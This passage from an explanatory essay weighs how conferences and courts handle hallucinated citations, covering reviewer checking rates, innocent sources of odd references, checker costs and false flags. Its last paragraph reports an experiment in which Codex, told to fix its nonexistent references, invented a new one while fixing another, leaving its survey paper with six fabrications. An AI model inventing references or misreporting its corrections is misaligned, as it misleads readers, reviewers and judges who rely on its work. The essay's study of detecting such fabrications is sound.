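Wrongly flagging a citation amounts to accusing a named person of misconduct, while missing a fabricated one leaves work for reviewers, opposing parties and judges. Stringhini and Blackburn are more concerned about missed fabrications. They call hallucinated references academic misconduct and want conferences to reject every paper that contains one. They think letting authors replace the reference isn't enough, because the claim the AI attached to it would remain in the paper. They also think it's unfair to expect reviewers to validate a paper that AI has generated.

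Reviewers are not a strong safeguard against fabricated citations. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 97 researchers, and 76.7% of the reviewers among them said they did not check references thoroughly. In court, the opponent's lawyers may have to search, at their client's expense, for a decision that does not exist, as Avianca's lawyers did, and the judge may then have to search again and hold a hearing.

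The argument for rejection depends on the accusation being correct, and some references that look invented have an innocent origin. İlter found a Nature article by two journalists under the name "Jo, A." The name resembles that of the article's illustrator, Pawel Jońca, so the error probably came from a database that recorded the wrong credit. ACM, a large publisher of computing research, displays some unregistered identifiers in the form of DOIs. A checker that tries to open them will always fail, even if the author copied them exactly.

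A pattern of suspect references across a paper is better evidence of fabrication than a single one. Eleven of the 13 fabrications that İlter found were in two of the 50 papers, and one of these papers attributed two different works to the same invented co-authors. Independent mistakes would seldom produce such a pattern. A conference could reasonably treat several such references as grounds for rejection and ask for an explanation if there is only one, although neither ICLR nor ACL described such a distinction.

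Human review makes false flags less harmful, but it takes people's time. In a large scan by Russinovich and colleagues, RefChecker cost about four cents per paper, so screening all of ICLR's submissions at that price would cost about $800. Hallucinator raised 1.3 false flags per NeurIPS paper, and the same rate at ICLR would leave about 25,000 for people to clear. Skipping this review would save a conference's volunteers time but harm authors whose references were sound.

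Authors could clear many of these flags before submitting, when a mistake by the checker would take only a few minutes to sort out. Stringhini and Blackburn acknowledge that a public tool may also help people hide careless use of AI, but they still want authors to remove fake references early. Readers can at least check a claim against a real reference.

Asking the model that wrote the references to correct them is less dependable. The two researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 each write a survey paper, then told them to fix any nonexistent references. Opus corrected two of its three nonexistent references. Codex corrected one of its six but invented another, so its paper still had six.
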